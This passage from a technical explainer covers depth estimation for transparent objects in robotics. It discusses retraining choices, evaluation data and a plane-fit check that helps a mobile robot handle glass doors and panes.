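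Boxes and bags need a separate decision because an arm that takes an item out of a clear plastic box has to know where both the box and the item are. One corrected depth per pixel is not enough for that. A model that predicts several depths per pixel suits this task better in principle, but the published ordering scores can't replace a trial with the actual boxes.

### A mobile robot

A robot driving through an office with glass walls has less time to process each image, and a single error could do more harm. At ten images per second, ten diffusion steps for every pane would be hard to fit into the 100 milliseconds available for each image. The robot always needs the distance to the nearest surface, so there is one correct convention to train. The glass is also a permanent part of the building. These conditions favour retraining, or choosing a base model that already predicts the depth of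 the front of the glass.

The evidence for large panes is weaker than for cups and bottles. ClearGrasp's images, TDoF20 and the touch experiments all use objects on tables, and Booster contains mostly small objects. LingBot-Depth produced complete depth maps for videos of a glass lobby and an aquarium tunnel where the cameras left large gaps, but those videos have no true depth to compare with, so the accuracy of the maps is unknown. The engineers should therefore record panes in the building, measure their distance with ultrasound or a tape measure, and keep some panes out of training for the final test.

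Suppose the retrained model still gives a wrong depth on 50 of 1,000 panes. If a detector finds 80% of those, 10 remain without a warning. As with stereo, the engineers have to measure the detection rate on panes the model gets wrong.

A plane fitted to the door frame can check the retrained model's output. For the glass door described earlier, the plane puts the centre at 2.22 m. If the model gives 2.25 m, the two agree and the robot can plan its route around the closed door. If the model gives 4 m, either the door is open or the model has estimated the distance to something behind the glass, so the robot slows down and takes an ultrasound reading before it reaches the frame. Fitting the plane takes almost no computing time. The detector of Lu and colleagues is slightly too slow for ten images per second, but it could run on every second or third image.
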